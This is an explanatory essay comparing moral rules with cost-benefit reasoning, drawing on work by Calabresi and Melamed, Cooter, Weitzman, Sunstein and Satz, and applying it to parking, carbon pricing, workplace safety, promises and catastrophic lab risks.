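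Bazerman and Greene's best evidence comes from a case where people judge differently when they can compare the options. Participants read about a company that sells an unprofitable cancer drug for $3 a pill. One group judged how ethical it was for the company to raise the price to $9. Another judged how ethical it was to sell the drug to a firm that the company knew would charge $15. The price rise was rated less ethical than the sale. But a third group, which saw both options, thought the sale was worse.

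Patients pay $6 more in one case and $12 more in the other, so the third group's answer is easier to defend. The experiment shows that people can overlook a harm when somebody else carries it out. It doesn't show that they should calculate instead of following rules, since a rule against getting others to do harm on one's behalf would also condemn the sale.

Each side said the other had no evidence that its method generally leads to better results, and both were right. Both cited a 1979 article in which the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that crude formulas can outperform expert judgement. Bennis and his colleagues used it to support simple rules, and Bazerman and Greene used it to support analysis. A crude formula has elements of both, since the person using it adds up the relevant factors but gives them fixed weights and ignores whatever seems special about the case.

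They also disagreed about how much harm a flawed analysis does. Bazerman and Greene said an analysis only has to be better than the alternative, and that analysts should correct estimates they know to be biased. Bennis and colleagues compared an incomplete analysis to a pollster's sample, which can leave people out but must be unbiased. They had reviewed many studies suggesting that people are bad at estimating costs and benefits without bias. They also thought a rule can draw on the experience of many generations, including costs and benefits that no analyst could list. That seems right as long as the world hasn't changed much since people learned the rule.

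Bennis and colleagues ended up closer to their critics than their first article suggested. They agreed that neither rules nor calculation is enough for good decisions, and said they had stressed the merits of rules because most researchers ignored those merits.

### Deciding what to count

In *The Limits of Cost-Benefit Calculation* (2010), the psychologist Barry Schwartz agreed with Bennis and his colleagues but thought that the same limits apply to decision making in general. He wrote that closed-world assumptions are almost never true, and that cost-benefit analysis "often substitutes counting for thinking" without them.

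Schwartz's later article *Beware of economics* (2014) shows what he meant through the example of Michael Pollan, a journalist who bought a young steer and followed it to slaughter. Corn-fed beef is cheaper in the shops than grass-fed beef, but Pollan asked what the shop price leaves out. The table uses invented figures for a pound of beef.

| | Corn-fed | Grass-fed |
|---|---|---|
| Shop price | $6.00 | $8.00 |
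| Subsidies for growing the corn | $0.50 | $0 |
| Illness from drug-resistant bacteria | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Illness from eating fattier meat | $1.50 | $0.60 |
| Total | $9.00 | $8.70 |

Corn-fed beef is cheaper only if the analyst leaves out the last kind of illness. An analyst who thinks adults are responsible for their own diets will leave it out, and one who thinks the public ends up paying their hospital bills will include it. An economist can estimate the $1.50 but can't determine whether it belongs in the table. Schwartz thinks citizens should decide this by arguing about it, and that they give up a responsibility if they let the accountants decide for them.

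He is right that someone has to choose what to count before anyone can count it. But as his commentary implies, people who follow rules have the same problem. A rancher whose rule is to harm nobody still has to decide whether selling a customer the fatty steak he asked for harms him. According to Bennis and colleagues, Tetlock and Gregory Mitchell took a similar view in their own commentary. They thought that closed-world assumptions are not a flaw unique to cost-benefit analysis, and that the assumptions should be judged by whether they capture what is most relevant.

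### Shortcuts that misfire

In 2005 Cass Sunstein, who later worked with Posner to defend the pricing of moral commitments, argued that many moral rules are mental shortcuts. They work well in the situations people usually face, but they go wrong when people keep applying them in cases where the reason for the rule is missing.

One such rule is to punish betrayals of trust. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two cars at the same price. In a serious accident, drivers of the first car had a 2 per cent chance of dying from the impact. Drivers of the second had a 1 per cent chance, plus a 1 in 10,000 chance that the airbag itself would kill them. Out of 10,000 drivers in serious accidents, about 200 would die in the first car and 101 in the second, yet more than two-thirds of people chose the first. When asked to choose simply between a 2 per cent and a 1.01 per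 cent risk, people took the lower one. Sunstein thinks those who chose the first car reacted to the airbag as they would to a babysitter who had hurt a child.

Sunstein's other main example is Sandel's objection to tradable pollution permits. He thinks Sandel relies on the rule that nobody should be allowed to do wrong for a fee. That is a good rule for assault, because the right number of assaults is zero. But some pollution is a by-product of things people need, such as electricity, so the right amount isn't zero, and Sunstein sees nothing wrong with charging for it.

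The airbag example is convincing because hardly anybody, after thinking about it, wants to double their risk of dying. The pollution example is weaker because Sandel's remaining objection, that rich countries are outsourcing an obligation, may be mistaken but doesn't come from confusing pollution with assault.

The law professor Barbara Fried pointed out a more general difficulty. Sunstein cannot show that a shortcut has failed without knowing what it was meant to achieve. People will spend millions to rescue a child who has fallen down a well, but almost all of them would refuse to spend a tenth as much on safety measures that would save a hundred lives. They may be misapplying a rule about saving lives, or they may hold a separate principle that it is wrong to stand by while a particular child is dying.

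Sunstein tried to avoid this kind of dispute by asking his readers to accept only that consequences matter to some extent. Another law professor, Matthew Adler, replied that this isn't enough, because someone can agree that consequences matter and still think a different principle matters more in Sunstein's examples. The examples count as mistakes only for people who think consequences often take priority.

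Sunstein complained that people set the same penalty for a company whether it would respond by making safer products or by withdrawing a useful one. Elizabeth Anderson objected that this made sense for jurors, whose job is to decide what the defendant deserves. Legislators and regulators know more about the wider effects and are better placed to deal with them.

Sunstein thought that judging case by case might lead to more moral mistakes than following simple rules, especially because people so often have something to gain from a particular answer. He never claimed that people would be better off without their moral shortcuts.

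### A small error in one's own favour

Suppose a factory machine has a fault that could kill a worker. The repair would cost the manager $1 million from his budget. He values a life at $14.2 million, as the Department of Transportation does. His engineer thinks the fault has about an 8 per cent chance of killing somebody before the machine is due for replacement, but says the chance could be anywhere from 5 to 11 per cent.

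| Estimated chance of a death | Expected harm | Is the $1 million repair worth it? |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | $1,136,000 | Yes |
| 7% | $994,000 | No |

The manager only has to favour 7 per cent. He doesn't need to lie, and nobody could prove him wrong, since 7 per cent is well within the engineer's range. If he works out the chance in several steps, he can choose a slightly low figure at each. Suppose he multiplies the chance that the fault will develop, the chance that someone will be standing nearby and the chance that the injury will be fatal, and puts each 10 per cent too low. His answer will be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, of the true figure.

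A rule to repair every fault with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone would be much harder to get around, because he would have to underestimate the risk by a factor of 80. But it would also make him spend $1 million on a fault with a 1 per cent chance of killing someone, where the expected harm is only $142,000.

A welfarist can use these figures to defend calculation. A small bias changes the decision only when the costs and benefits are close, and then the loss is small. If the manager skips the repair when the risk is 8 per cent, the loss is $136,000, whereas following the rule wastes $858,000 when the risk is 1 per cent. So the argument from self-serving error works only if the errors are large, and people make large errors more easily by leaving something out than by adjusting a number in their favour.

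Schwartz gives the example of American bankers who fought new regulations after the 2008 financial crisis by arguing that the rules would cost more than 3 per cent of economic output and up to 7.5 million jobs. Even if accurate, those figures could not show that the regulations were a bad idea, because they left out what another crisis would cost. Some estimates put the cost of the 2008 crisis as high as $150,000 for every person in the country.

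### Are rules any harder to bend?

Ngo thinks that people who worried about AI deceived themselves in a similar way. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a post about his retrospective, quotes his name for one pattern, "jumping down the slippery slope". Someone decides that a bad outcome is inevitable, concludes that their contributing to it matters little, and ends up bringing it about sooner. Ngo's main example is Sam Altman's email to Elon Musk about founding OpenAI. Altman thought that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. One reader doubted that this was a mistake in reasoning and thought Altman had simply seen a chance to gain power.

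Readers commenting on the retrospective in 2026 discussed whether strict rules would have protected people better. One suggested that it is probably harder to explain away a rule than to adjust an estimate. Another replied that people can bend rules too, by finding loopholes, reinterpreting the rule or choosing a more convenient one. Everyone in a group may agree that integrity is essential, but some will think it only forbids lying while others think it requires them to volunteer everything important. People also disagree about whether they have a duty not to make AI more capable, so someone who wants a job doing that can find a principle that allows it.

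The reply was that rules become hard for a member to change once a community has formed around them. But someone who judges by consequences can change her mind whenever the evidence changes, and the evidence about AI changes constantly. Neither she nor anyone else can easily tell whether she has learned something new or just wants to join an AI company.

Another reader thought the right rules were ones a five-year-old would know, such as telling the truth and not building the thing one is warning against. But a community can stick to bad rules. Another comment pointed out that Thomas Carlyle coined the phrase "dismal science" while defending slavery against economists such as John Stuart Mill.

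The point about stickiness seems the most useful, and it applies to more than rules. People are less able to fool themselves when somebody set the standard before they had a stake in it, and when others can see them depart from it. A rule to repair every fault above a certain risk meets both conditions, but a rule to act with integrity is too vague to meet the second. An estimate can meet both too. Officials at the Department of Transportation can't pick a value of life to suit a favourite project, because the department publishes one figure for all projects. If the factory had to use the engineer's 8 per cent, the manager would have had no other figure to rely on.

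### Rules that results justify

Mill and Henry Sidgwick, both utilitarians, thought that ordinary morality consists largely of rules that usually make people happier. R. M. Hare developed this into the two-level view. People choose the rules at what he called the critical level, when they have enough time and information. At the intuitive level, they obey the rules and feel guilty if they don't. So a utilitarian can support the factory's repair rule, even though it sometimes wastes money, if managers who calculate would do worse over the years.

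The psychologist Jonathan Baron accepts this kind of reasoning in *Moral rules* (2011), a response to Bennis and his colleagues. He imagines someone who has concluded that an act of terrorism would be for the greater good. Earlier terrorists were just as sure of the same conclusion and were obviously wrong. Suppose the attack would save 50 lives overall if he is right and kill 20 people for nothing if he is wrong. It would save lives on average only if his chance of being right were more than 20 in 70, or about 29 per cent. If only one in a hundred such people has been right, the average result would be a net loss of 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 50 = 19.3 lives. He should keep to the rule against harming civilians, and he can do so without deceiving himself, because he expects the rule to lead to better results.

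Baron doesn't think this excuses the participants in the experiments. In several studies, people admitted when asked that the option they had chosen wasn't the one with the best consequences overall. The problems weren't hard either. Some people opposed a vaccine whose side effects were no more serious than the disease and much rarer, which they could see by comparing two numbers. Baron asks why anyone should follow a rule that harms people more than necessary.

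Sunstein's account suggests a partial answer. People who have learned a rule thoroughly may feel bound by it even in an invented case where it does no good, and we may have to accept this if we want people who are reliable in real cases. Their reliability is a reason to want people to have such habits, but it doesn't make their answer to the invented case correct.

The two-level view has more trouble when a person has good reason to think that an exception would do more good. If people may calculate whenever a case looks exceptional, the factory manager will soon come to see most of his faults as exceptional. But people who may never calculate will sometimes let others die to follow a rule whose only purpose was to save them. Hare says people should calculate when rules conflict or the situation is very unusual, but they still have to judge when that is. Someone who keeps a promise because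 she owes it to another person has less of a problem, since she has no reason to keep checking whether keeping it does more good.

### What evidence would decide it

People learn from results when they can see them. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2026), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, gave 2,328 participants realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one option and cost-benefit reasoning the other. Participants saw the consequences of each decision before they faced the next dilemma. Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues write in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* that people in such studies generally come to rely more on whichever approach has led to better outcomes.

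The researchers chose the consequences, so these experiments can't show which approach works better elsewhere. They suggest that people's trust in rules or in calculation depends partly on luck. Outside the laboratory, the lessons people draw from outcomes are also often misleading. If the manager ignores a fault with an 8 per cent chance of killing someone, there is a 92 per cent chance that no one dies, and he may then conclude that he judged it well.

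A better test would use real decisions. A firm with several hundred factories could tell managers at a random half of them to repair every fault above a fixed risk, and managers at the rest to compare costs and benefits. In each half, some managers would pay for repairs from their own budgets and others from a central fund. Outside engineers would make their own estimate of every risk, and the firm would record deaths, injuries and spending over many years.

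If managers who pay for their own repairs estimate lower risks than the engineers do, but managers who draw on the central fund don't, self-interest is distorting the estimates. The firm could then compare the harm this causes with the money the fixed rule wastes. If both groups of managers agree with the engineers, the argument from self-serving error fails, at least in factories. Neither result would change the mind of someone who thinks workers have a right to safe machines whatever the cost, because she doesn't judge the managers by total costs and benefits.

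The result would also depend on which faults the researchers included. Mostly trivial faults would make the rule look wasteful, while mostly borderline ones would give the calculating managers more chances to make mistakes. Bennis and colleagues thought the hardest task in this field might be comparing ways of deciding without letting the researchers' framing of the problem determine the result. The firm could reduce this difficulty by including every fault its inspectors found.

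## When to price a harm and when to forbid it

In everyday life, people switch between rules and calculation all the time. *When do you do cost-benefit and when do you do social obligation?* (2016), a blog post by a university teacher, describes two cases the writer finds easy: deciding how fast to drive purely by costs and benefits, and helping a friend in trouble purely out of obligation. The writer admits that the boundary between the two is much harder to find. Even the driving case is less simple than it looks, because fast drivers endanger other people, and governments set speed limits instead of charging drivers to go faster.

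People who hold the fourth view think economic reasoning suits only some obligations, and several have proposed ways to tell which. The lawyers and economists among them mostly consider what officials know and whether people can bargain, while the philosophers consider what is for sale and who is selling it.

### Three ways to protect a right

Calabresi and Melamed start with what they call an entitlement, which is the law's decision about whose interest should win. If Taney likes noise and his neighbour Marshall likes silence, the law has to favour one of them. It then has to decide how to protect the winner. Suppose Marshall has a right to silence:

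- Under a property rule, Taney may make noise only if Marshall agrees to sell him the right, at a price Marshall accepts.
- Under a liability rule, Taney may make noise without asking, but he has to pay Marshall an amount that a court or another official sets.
- Under a rule of inalienability, Marshall may not sell his silence even if he wants to.

The law can protect the same thing in all three ways. A private buyer needs Taney's consent to buy his house, the government can take it for a road if it pays compensation, and a sale that Taney agrees to while drunk isn't valid.

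Property rules work well when bargaining is easy, because owners can decide for themselves what their rights are worth. Calabresi and Melamed illustrate how bargaining can fail with the example of Guidacres, a tract of land that 1,000 people own in equal plots. Each owner values their plot at $8,000, so the land is worth $8 million to them. A nearby town has 100,000 residents who would each pay $100 to turn it into a park, or $10 million in all. But an owner who guesses this has a reason to hold out for more. If 200 owners demand $20,000 each and the rest accept $8,000, the land costs $10.4 million and the town gives up. Under a liability rule, the town pays each owner $8,000 and builds the park.

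The liability rule can also harm people. An owner who grew up on her plot may sincerely be unwilling to sell for less than $12,000. Officials cannot tell her from a neighbour who is bluffing, so she gets $8,000, which is $4,000 less than the plot is worth to her.

A driver likewise cannot negotiate in advance with every pedestrian he might hit, so he pays what a court decides if he injures one. Calabresi and Melamed argue that a thief shouldn't be allowed to just pay for what he took, because unlike the driver, he knew what he was going to take and from whom, and could have offered to buy it. If he only had to pay the market value, he could turn anyone's property rule into a liability rule whenever he liked. The law therefore punishes him as well as making him pay, and would have reason to do so even if it caught every thief.

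The father at the day-care centre is more like the thief than the driver, because he knows who will have to stay late because of him and can phone her.

Calabresi and Melamed give several reasons for forbidding a sale. The sale may harm other people, as when a landowner sells to a polluter and the neighbours are too numerous to organise and stop him. People may want to protect themselves from temptation, like Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. Officials may think they know better than the seller what is good for her. A sale may also distress others in a way that nobody can value objectively, which Calabresi and Melamed call a "moralism". Their example is a man who is unhappy when he sees people sell themselves into slavery.

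The last reason is the least convincing. Few people think slavery is wrong mainly because it upsets third parties. Calabresi and Melamed admit that explaining rights only by efficiency and the distribution of wealth "does not seem wholly satisfactory". They also warn that a ban makes some people richer and others poorer, whatever its stated purpose. For example, a town might preserve open land to benefit the poor but keep suburban houses too expensive for them as a result.

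Legal writers usually chose between banning pollution, making the polluter pay for the harm, and allowing it. Calabresi and Melamed added a fourth rule. Suppose a factory that employs poor workers burns cheap coal, and the smoke does $3 million of harm a year to a rich neighbourhood. Better coal would cost another $1 million. If a court bans the smoke or makes the factory pay for the harm, the factory may close. Under the fourth rule, the homeowners can make the factory switch if they pay it the extra $1 million. They are still $2 million better off, and the workers keep their jobs. But anyone who thinks the factory owes its neighbours clean air will object that the victims are paying.

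Other scholars have since questioned the advice to use property rules when bargaining is easy. *Optional Law in Property* reports that many of them think certain kinds of liability rule would be more efficient even then. Several property scholars have replied that the examples in this literature are not really about property.

### Knowing the harm or knowing the right conduct

A liability rule requires an official to put a figure on the harm. According to a 1985 summary in *Regulation*, Robert Cooter concluded in his article on prices and sanctions that officials should charge a price if they can measure the harm in each case but don't know how much of the activity there should be. They should impose a sanction if they know how people ought to behave but can't measure the harm in each case.

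Suppose engineers find that a loaded lorry does 40 cents of damage to the road per mile. The transport ministry doesn't know which deliveries are worth making, so it makes sense to charge 40 cents a mile and let the firms decide. A hospital is in the opposite position with surgeons who don't wash their hands. It knows they should always wash, but it can rarely trace an infection to a particular surgeon. If it charged $50 for each missed wash, it would be guessing at the harm and inviting surgeons to decide whether skipping a wash was worth $50.

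Cooter thought parts of the law already follow this pattern. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, which works like a price. Under negligence, it pays only if it was less careful than it should have been, which works like a sanction.

Some people will treat any sanction as a price. If the fine is $100 and they expect to be caught one time in ten, they think of the offence as costing $10. According to an explainer of Cooter's theory, most people will obey a reasonable standard anyway.

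Officials sometimes know both the size of the harm and the right amount of the conduct, and then Cooter's rule gives no answer. With shoplifting, the price tag shows the harm and the right amount of theft is zero. Nobody concludes that shops should let people steal for a price, and the argument that the thief could have offered to buy the goods explains why better than Cooter's rule does. Officials may also know neither, as is usual with new technologies.

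### When damage rises steeply

Someone who cares only about costs and benefits may still want a firm limit. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, imagined a regulator who wants a firm to clean the air. The regulator can pay the firm a price for each unit of cleaning, or charge it for each unit left undone, and let it decide how much to do. Alternatively, it can order a fixed amount. If the regulator knew everything, both methods would give the same result. The difference comes from not knowing exactly what cleaning will cost the firm:

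Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

- Δ (delta) is the net benefit the regulator expects from the best price, minus the net benefit it expects from the best limit. If Δ is positive, the price is better, and if it is negative, the limit is.
- σ² (sigma squared) is the variance of the regulator's estimate of what one more unit of cleaning costs, or the average of the squared errors.
- B″ is how fast the benefit of one more unit changes as the air gets cleaner. It is negative because each extra unit helps less than the one before. A large negative number means that damage rises steeply as the air gets dirtier.
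- C″ is how fast the cost of one more unit rises as the firm does more cleaning. It is positive.

Suppose the regulator expects the last unit of cleaning to cost $10, but it is equally likely to cost $8 or $12. The error is $2 either way, so σ² = 4. Let C″ = 1, so each further unit costs $1 more than the one before.

If damage rises gently, with B″ = −0.5, then Δ = 4 × (−0.5 + 1) / (2 × 1²) = 1, and the price is better by $1. If it rises steeply, with B″ = −3, then Δ = 4 × (−3 + 1) / (2 × 1²) = −4, and the limit is better by $4.

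Suppose cleaning turns out to cost $2 a unit more than expected. The firm should then clean a little less. With a price of $10, it stops when the last unit costs $10, which is two units short of the target. With a limit, it still cleans the full amount the regulator ordered.

| When cleaning costs $2 a unit more than expected | Damage rises gently (B″ = −0.5) | Damage rises steeply (B″ = −3) |
|---|---|---|
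| Best amount of cleaning | 1.33 units below target | 0.5 units below target |
| Amount with a price | 2 units below target | 2 units below target |
| Loss from using a price | $0.33 | $4.50 |
| Amount with a limit | On target | On target |
| Loss from using a limit | $1.33 | $0.50 |

The losses are the same if cleaning turns out to be $2 cheaper and the firm does too much of it. The firm's response to the price doesn't depend on the damage, so it misses the target by two units whether the error hardly matters or is a disaster.

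Weitzman gives the example of a river just clean enough to swim in, which slightly more pollution would spoil. Another example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. Announcing a price for flights would be foolish because the right number might not turn up. He also noticed that a wrong price can do far more damage than a wrong limit. If C″ were 0.1 in the gentle case, the firm would respond so strongly to a small price error that Δ would be −80.

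Prices do better than limits when there are many polluters whose costs differ, because those who can clean up cheaply will do more of it. So the formula doesn't favour limits in general. Weitzman thought economists had at least a vague preference for prices that their own theory didn't justify, and he pointed out that large companies hardly ever use prices to run their own departments.

The regulator's uncertainty about the damage doesn't appear in Weitzman's formula because, as long as it is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs, it makes both methods worse by the same amount. Weitzman's regulator needs only an average figure for the damage. Cooter would give up on prices when the harm is hard to measure, but he was thinking of officials who have to charge for harm case by case. Where an average is enough, not knowing the exact harm is a weaker reason for a sanction than Cooter's rule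 suggests.

Weitzman's limit also differs from a duty because the regulator sets it at the level expected to do the most good and would change it if the estimates changed. A person with a right to clean air would expect a further justification for changing the limit.

### What money should not buy

In *Money and commodities*, a chapter of his book *Spheres of Justice*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that we can't sensibly discuss the distribution of money until we know what it can buy. He thought each kind of good has its own principles of distribution. Politicians may properly win power by being persuasive, but a politician who uses that power to get better medical care or school places for his children has taken it outside its sphere. A passage quoted in *Spheres of Justice #3* (2019), part of a series of blog posts summarising the book, calls this tyranny. Walzer didn't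 mind if some people were richer and others held higher office, provided that an advantage in one sphere did not bring advantages in the rest.

Every society has what Michael Walzer called blocked exchanges, things that money can't buy. *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019) lists many of them, including people, votes, officials' decisions, criminal justice, and exemption from military service and jury duty. Several involve duties. One reason a rich man shouldn't be able to buy his way out of these is that his money measures his success in the market, which has nothing to do with what citizens owe each other.

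In *Money and Complex Equality* (1995), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to sorting goods mainly by whether people exchange them for money. He argues that Walzer misunderstands how money affects the meaning of goods, and that people should question those meanings. This is a serious problem for using the list as a criterion, because a list made when Americans thought life insurance was profane would have recorded a convention that most people later gave up.

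Debra Satz, who had argued against Sandel that inequality explains more than corruption does, wanted criteria that depend less on convention. Satz (2010), in *Noxious Markets*, proposes four, and a market can fail badly on any of them:

- Weak agency: people don't understand what they are agreeing to, or someone else agrees on their behalf, as when parents send a child out to work.
- Vulnerability: one side is so desperate that it would accept almost any terms.
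- Extreme harm to individuals: the market leaves people destitute, for example, or unable to protect their basic interests.
- Extreme harm to society: the market undermines the conditions people need to deal with each other as equals, without begging or pushing others around.

Satz explains the ban on slavery by what it does to the slave's standing, so she doesn't need Marshall's appeal to unhappiness. Her last test also covers votes. Two people might both gain from the sale of a vote, but the poor would be much more likely to sell, and the rich would end up with power over them. She adds that, on one view of democracy, selling votes would be wrong even if the rich didn't buy them all, because citizens are supposed to use their votes to decide together what is good for everyone.

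A market that fails a test doesn't always need to be banned. If people lack information, the government can provide it, and if they are desperate, it can give them money or another source of what they need. Satz (2023), in *Democracy & "Noxious" Markets*, points out that a ban may simply drive a market underground. Nearly every country forbids the sale of kidneys, yet an illegal trade thrives.

Money can still have a place in moral disagreements. *Moral Market Design*, a 2019 law journal article by Krauss, proposes that vegetarians pay meat-eaters to stop eating meat. Suppose a man sees nothing wrong with eating meat but would give it up for a year for $50, and a vegetarian would pay him $100 to do so. Both would gain from a deal, and neither would think it made anything morally worse. Krauss's principle is that money should not outweigh a moral reason but may outweigh other kinds. A painter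 may paint a wall for money, but he shouldn't paint a racial slur on it for any sum. The meat-eater can accept payment because he believes he has no duty either way, but the father at the day-care centre has a duty that extra pay at his office should not outweigh.

### Six questions to ask about a harm

These writers start from different places, but most of their advice depends on a few facts about the case:

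- Can anyone measure the harm? If not, nobody can set an accurate price for it.
- Can the victims be identified and asked? If so, the person who wants to do the harm should usually ask them.
- Would payment leave the victims as well off as before?
- Is the harm reversible, and does it get much worse beyond some point?
- Does the duty matter mainly because people rely on it?
- Is the person paying more powerful than the person harmed?

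| | Is the harm measurable? | Can the victims consent? | Can payment repair it? | Does it depend on trust? | Is the payer more powerful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | Roughly | No, they are passing strangers | Mostly | Hardly | Seldom |
| Carbon emissions | With a very wide margin | No, many are not yet born | Often not | Between countries | Usually |
| Dangerous work | On average | Yes, but under pressure | Not if they die | Partly | Usually |
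| A broken promise | Sometimes | Yes, usually easily | Sometimes | Yes | It varies |
| A small chance of catastrophe | Hardly | No | No | Yes | Usually |

### Parking

Suppose parking a car for an hour on a busy shopping street costs other drivers $3 in time spent looking for a space. The city can estimate this cost, but it doesn't know whose errand matters most. It should charge about $3 an hour and let drivers decide whether to park, because the harm is small and soon over.

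The city should forbid parking next to a fire hydrant, because it knows that nobody should park there and even one car can do great damage by blocking the fire engine. It reserves spaces for disabled drivers for a different reason, so that disabled people can get to the shops like everyone else. A rich driver might happily pay $200 to use one of these spaces, and a surveyor might find that the disabled driver lost only $20 worth of time, but selling the space would defeat its purpose even if the city made money.

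The criteria conflict slightly even over an ordinary parking space. The $3 charge favours people who can easily afford it. Satz observes that Americans would dislike a market in cinema queue places because they have come to associate waiting one's turn with equality. A city could instead give every driver one free hour, but then people with trivial errands would take spaces from people with urgent ones. A price seems acceptable here because nobody's standing as a citizen depends on parking outside a particular shop.

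### Carbon emissions

Pricing the harm from carbon requires a moral decision about how much each death counts. The philosophers who compared Nikita's flight with arson used a figure of 0.000226 deaths per tonne. If each death counts for $14.2 million, the US Department of Transportation's value, a tonne does about $3,200 of harm. An analyst who based the value on what people in poorer countries could pay for safety might count each death at a tenth of that, and get $320 from the same estimate of deaths.

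Whatever the figure, Weitzman's formula favours a price in the short run. One year's emissions raise the amount of carbon dioxide in the air by less than 1 per cent, so each tonne emitted this year does nearly the same harm as the next, and B″ is close to zero. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (2019), by Weitzman and co-authors, finds that when pollution crosses borders, each government does best to choose between a price and a limit by comparing the slopes of its own benefits and costs. A government that follows this rule serves its own interests, but it may do much less than it owes to people abroad.

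The answer may change over several decades. If the ice sheets collapse beyond a certain temperature, damage rises steeply near that point, and nobody can undo it. Calabresi and Melamed suggested in 1972 that a society might limit how much pollution people can agree to, because future generations could inherit damage they could not reverse.

The conflict is partly about timescale, so a government can act on both answers by fixing the total for several decades and letting firms trade permits within it. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, which adds such permits to Weitzman's comparison, suggests that when a pollutant accumulates, firms should be able to save permits for later years. This makes sense for carbon, since a tonne emitted next year does about as much harm as one emitted this year.

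Neither a carbon price nor a permit compensates the victims unless someone sends them the money. The people who pay are mostly richer than the people who suffer, and those who suffer have not agreed to the harm. Carbon pricing seems to raise the same questions about consent and power as the trade in toxic waste, another of Satz's examples. An economist had suggested that rich countries could pay poor ones to take their waste, to the benefit of both. Satz replied that the poor countries had little bargaining power, and that corrupt governments might take the money while other people lived beside the dump. A carbon price is easier to defend than that trade if it reduces emissions, but it doesn't settle what the emitters owe.

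### Dangerous work

Workers can consent, which seems to favour a property rule. Suppose a safety harness costs a roofing firm $1,500 a year for each worker, and a roofer would do without one for an extra $1,000 a year. If the firm pays him $1,200 instead, he gains $200 and the firm gains $300.

Satz would ask whether a roofer offered an extra $1,200 to work without a harness understands the risk, and what will happen if he refuses. She would also ask how the deal affects other roofers. Once enough of them accept it, firms that provide harnesses have higher costs and lose contracts. Soon a roofer may not be able to find a job with a harness, and he will then be badly placed to insist on the extra $1,200. She makes a similar point about child labour. It may help one poor family, but when it is common it lowers adult wages until poor parents can hardly avoid it.

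An economist can reply that the extra pay will last as long as firms have to compete for roofers. Satz thinks employers usually have more bargaining power, because they can replace a worker more easily than he can replace his job, and because losing the job disrupts his whole family.

Her solution is to set a minimum level of protection that people can't sell. In *Noxious Markets*, she considers the Titanic, where passengers could buy tickets with or without a guaranteed place in a lifeboat. She doesn't think the state should stop well-informed people from choosing the cheaper ticket just for their own good. But if people can give up the right to a lifeboat, an employer can insist that his staff travel without one, and if the ship sinks, somebody will have to push them out of the boats. So the roofer shouldn't be able to give up his harness for higher pay, though his wages can still reflect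 whatever risk remains.

Power also affects how much risk there is. Satz cites research on a law that required drivers, but not passengers, to wear seat belts. At first more passengers died, because the drivers felt safer and took more risks. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff similarly argued that a ship's captain with a guaranteed place in a lifeboat may steer a riskier course. By the same reasoning, a manager who approves roof work without a harness should perhaps have to go up on the roof himself.

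The floor can harm the people it protects. A roofer who needs the $1,200 for his rent loses it, and the government may do nothing about the rent. Legal writers call this a double bind, because forbidding such a sale takes money from poor people and permitting it lets others exploit their poverty. *The Double Bind Revisited* (2025), which discusses markets for body parts, argues that even people who think such things should never be for sale must make some concession to the double bind if they want to improve the world as it is. The vulnerability test supports both sides here, and which side is stronger depends on whether anyone will offer the worker something better than the bad bargain.

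### A broken promise

Here the victim is usually easy to find, so the father should phone the teacher and ask. If she refuses every offer, he learns that none of them is enough for her, which no official could have told him. When he can't ask, as at the car crash, he may act first and make it up to her later, much as a liability rule would allow.

Cooter's rule can give a different answer. When a seller fails to deliver a widget and the buyer has to spend $10 more on a substitute, the harm is easy to measure, but a court may not know who should end up with the widget. Under the rule, that is a reason to set the price of breach at $10 and let the seller decide whether to deliver. But the rule ignores the loss of trust if the buyer thought the seller had firmly promised to deliver.

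Kelman's Arctic traveller is a harder case. He promised a friend that he would light a candle, and the friend has died, so nobody can release him. If he breaks the promise, nobody suffers a loss that he could measure or repair, and nobody will trust him less, because nobody knows. Most of the six questions are about victims and their losses, so they give him almost no reason to keep it. Anyone who still thinks he should keep it believes in a kind of duty that these criteria don't cover.

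### A small chance of catastrophe

Suppose a laboratory keeps a dangerous virus, and each year there is a one-in-a-million chance that it will escape and kill a million people. That is one expected death a year, valued at $14.2 million.

A liability rule would make the laboratory pay after the harm occurs. The bill would be $14.2 trillion, but if the laboratory owns only $50 million, it can't pay more than that. With a one-in-a-million chance of having to pay each year, its expected payment is $50 a year. So it has a financial reason to spend only about $50 a year on preventing an expected harm of $14.2 million a year.

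Charging the facility $14.2 million a year in advance would solve this problem if anyone knew the odds of a leak. If the annual chance is really one in 10,000 rather than one in a million, the right charge is $1.42 billion, a hundred times as much. Experience is unlikely to reveal the mistake, because fifty years without a leak are more than 99 per cent likely at either probability. Weitzman's point about avoiding very bad mistakes is a strong reason for a firm limit, since one leak could be so much worse than the next worst outcome.

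Cooter's rule also supports this, provided that officials know what the right conduct is. They may well know that the laboratory should have sealed rooms and that nobody should work alone, even if they can't say how much each precaution lowers the risk. They can then forbid work without these precautions.

It is much less clear whether officials should forbid the laboratory altogether. If its research has a two in a million chance each year of stopping a natural outbreak that would kill a million people, closing it would lead to two more deaths a year from such outbreaks, on average. The chance of stopping an outbreak is just as uncertain as the chance of an escape. If officials forbid every activity that might conceivably cause a disaster, they will also forbid some that prevent disasters.

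Calabresi and Melamed suggest that when nobody knows whether a benefit is worth its cost, the cost should fall on whoever is in the best position to find out. The laboratory knows its own locks and staff better than any official, so the law could require it to show that it is safe before it opens. But the laboratory also has the most to gain from a low estimate of the risk, like the factory manager who prefers 7 per cent to 8. The people it might kill have the opposite interest, but they have no access to the building.
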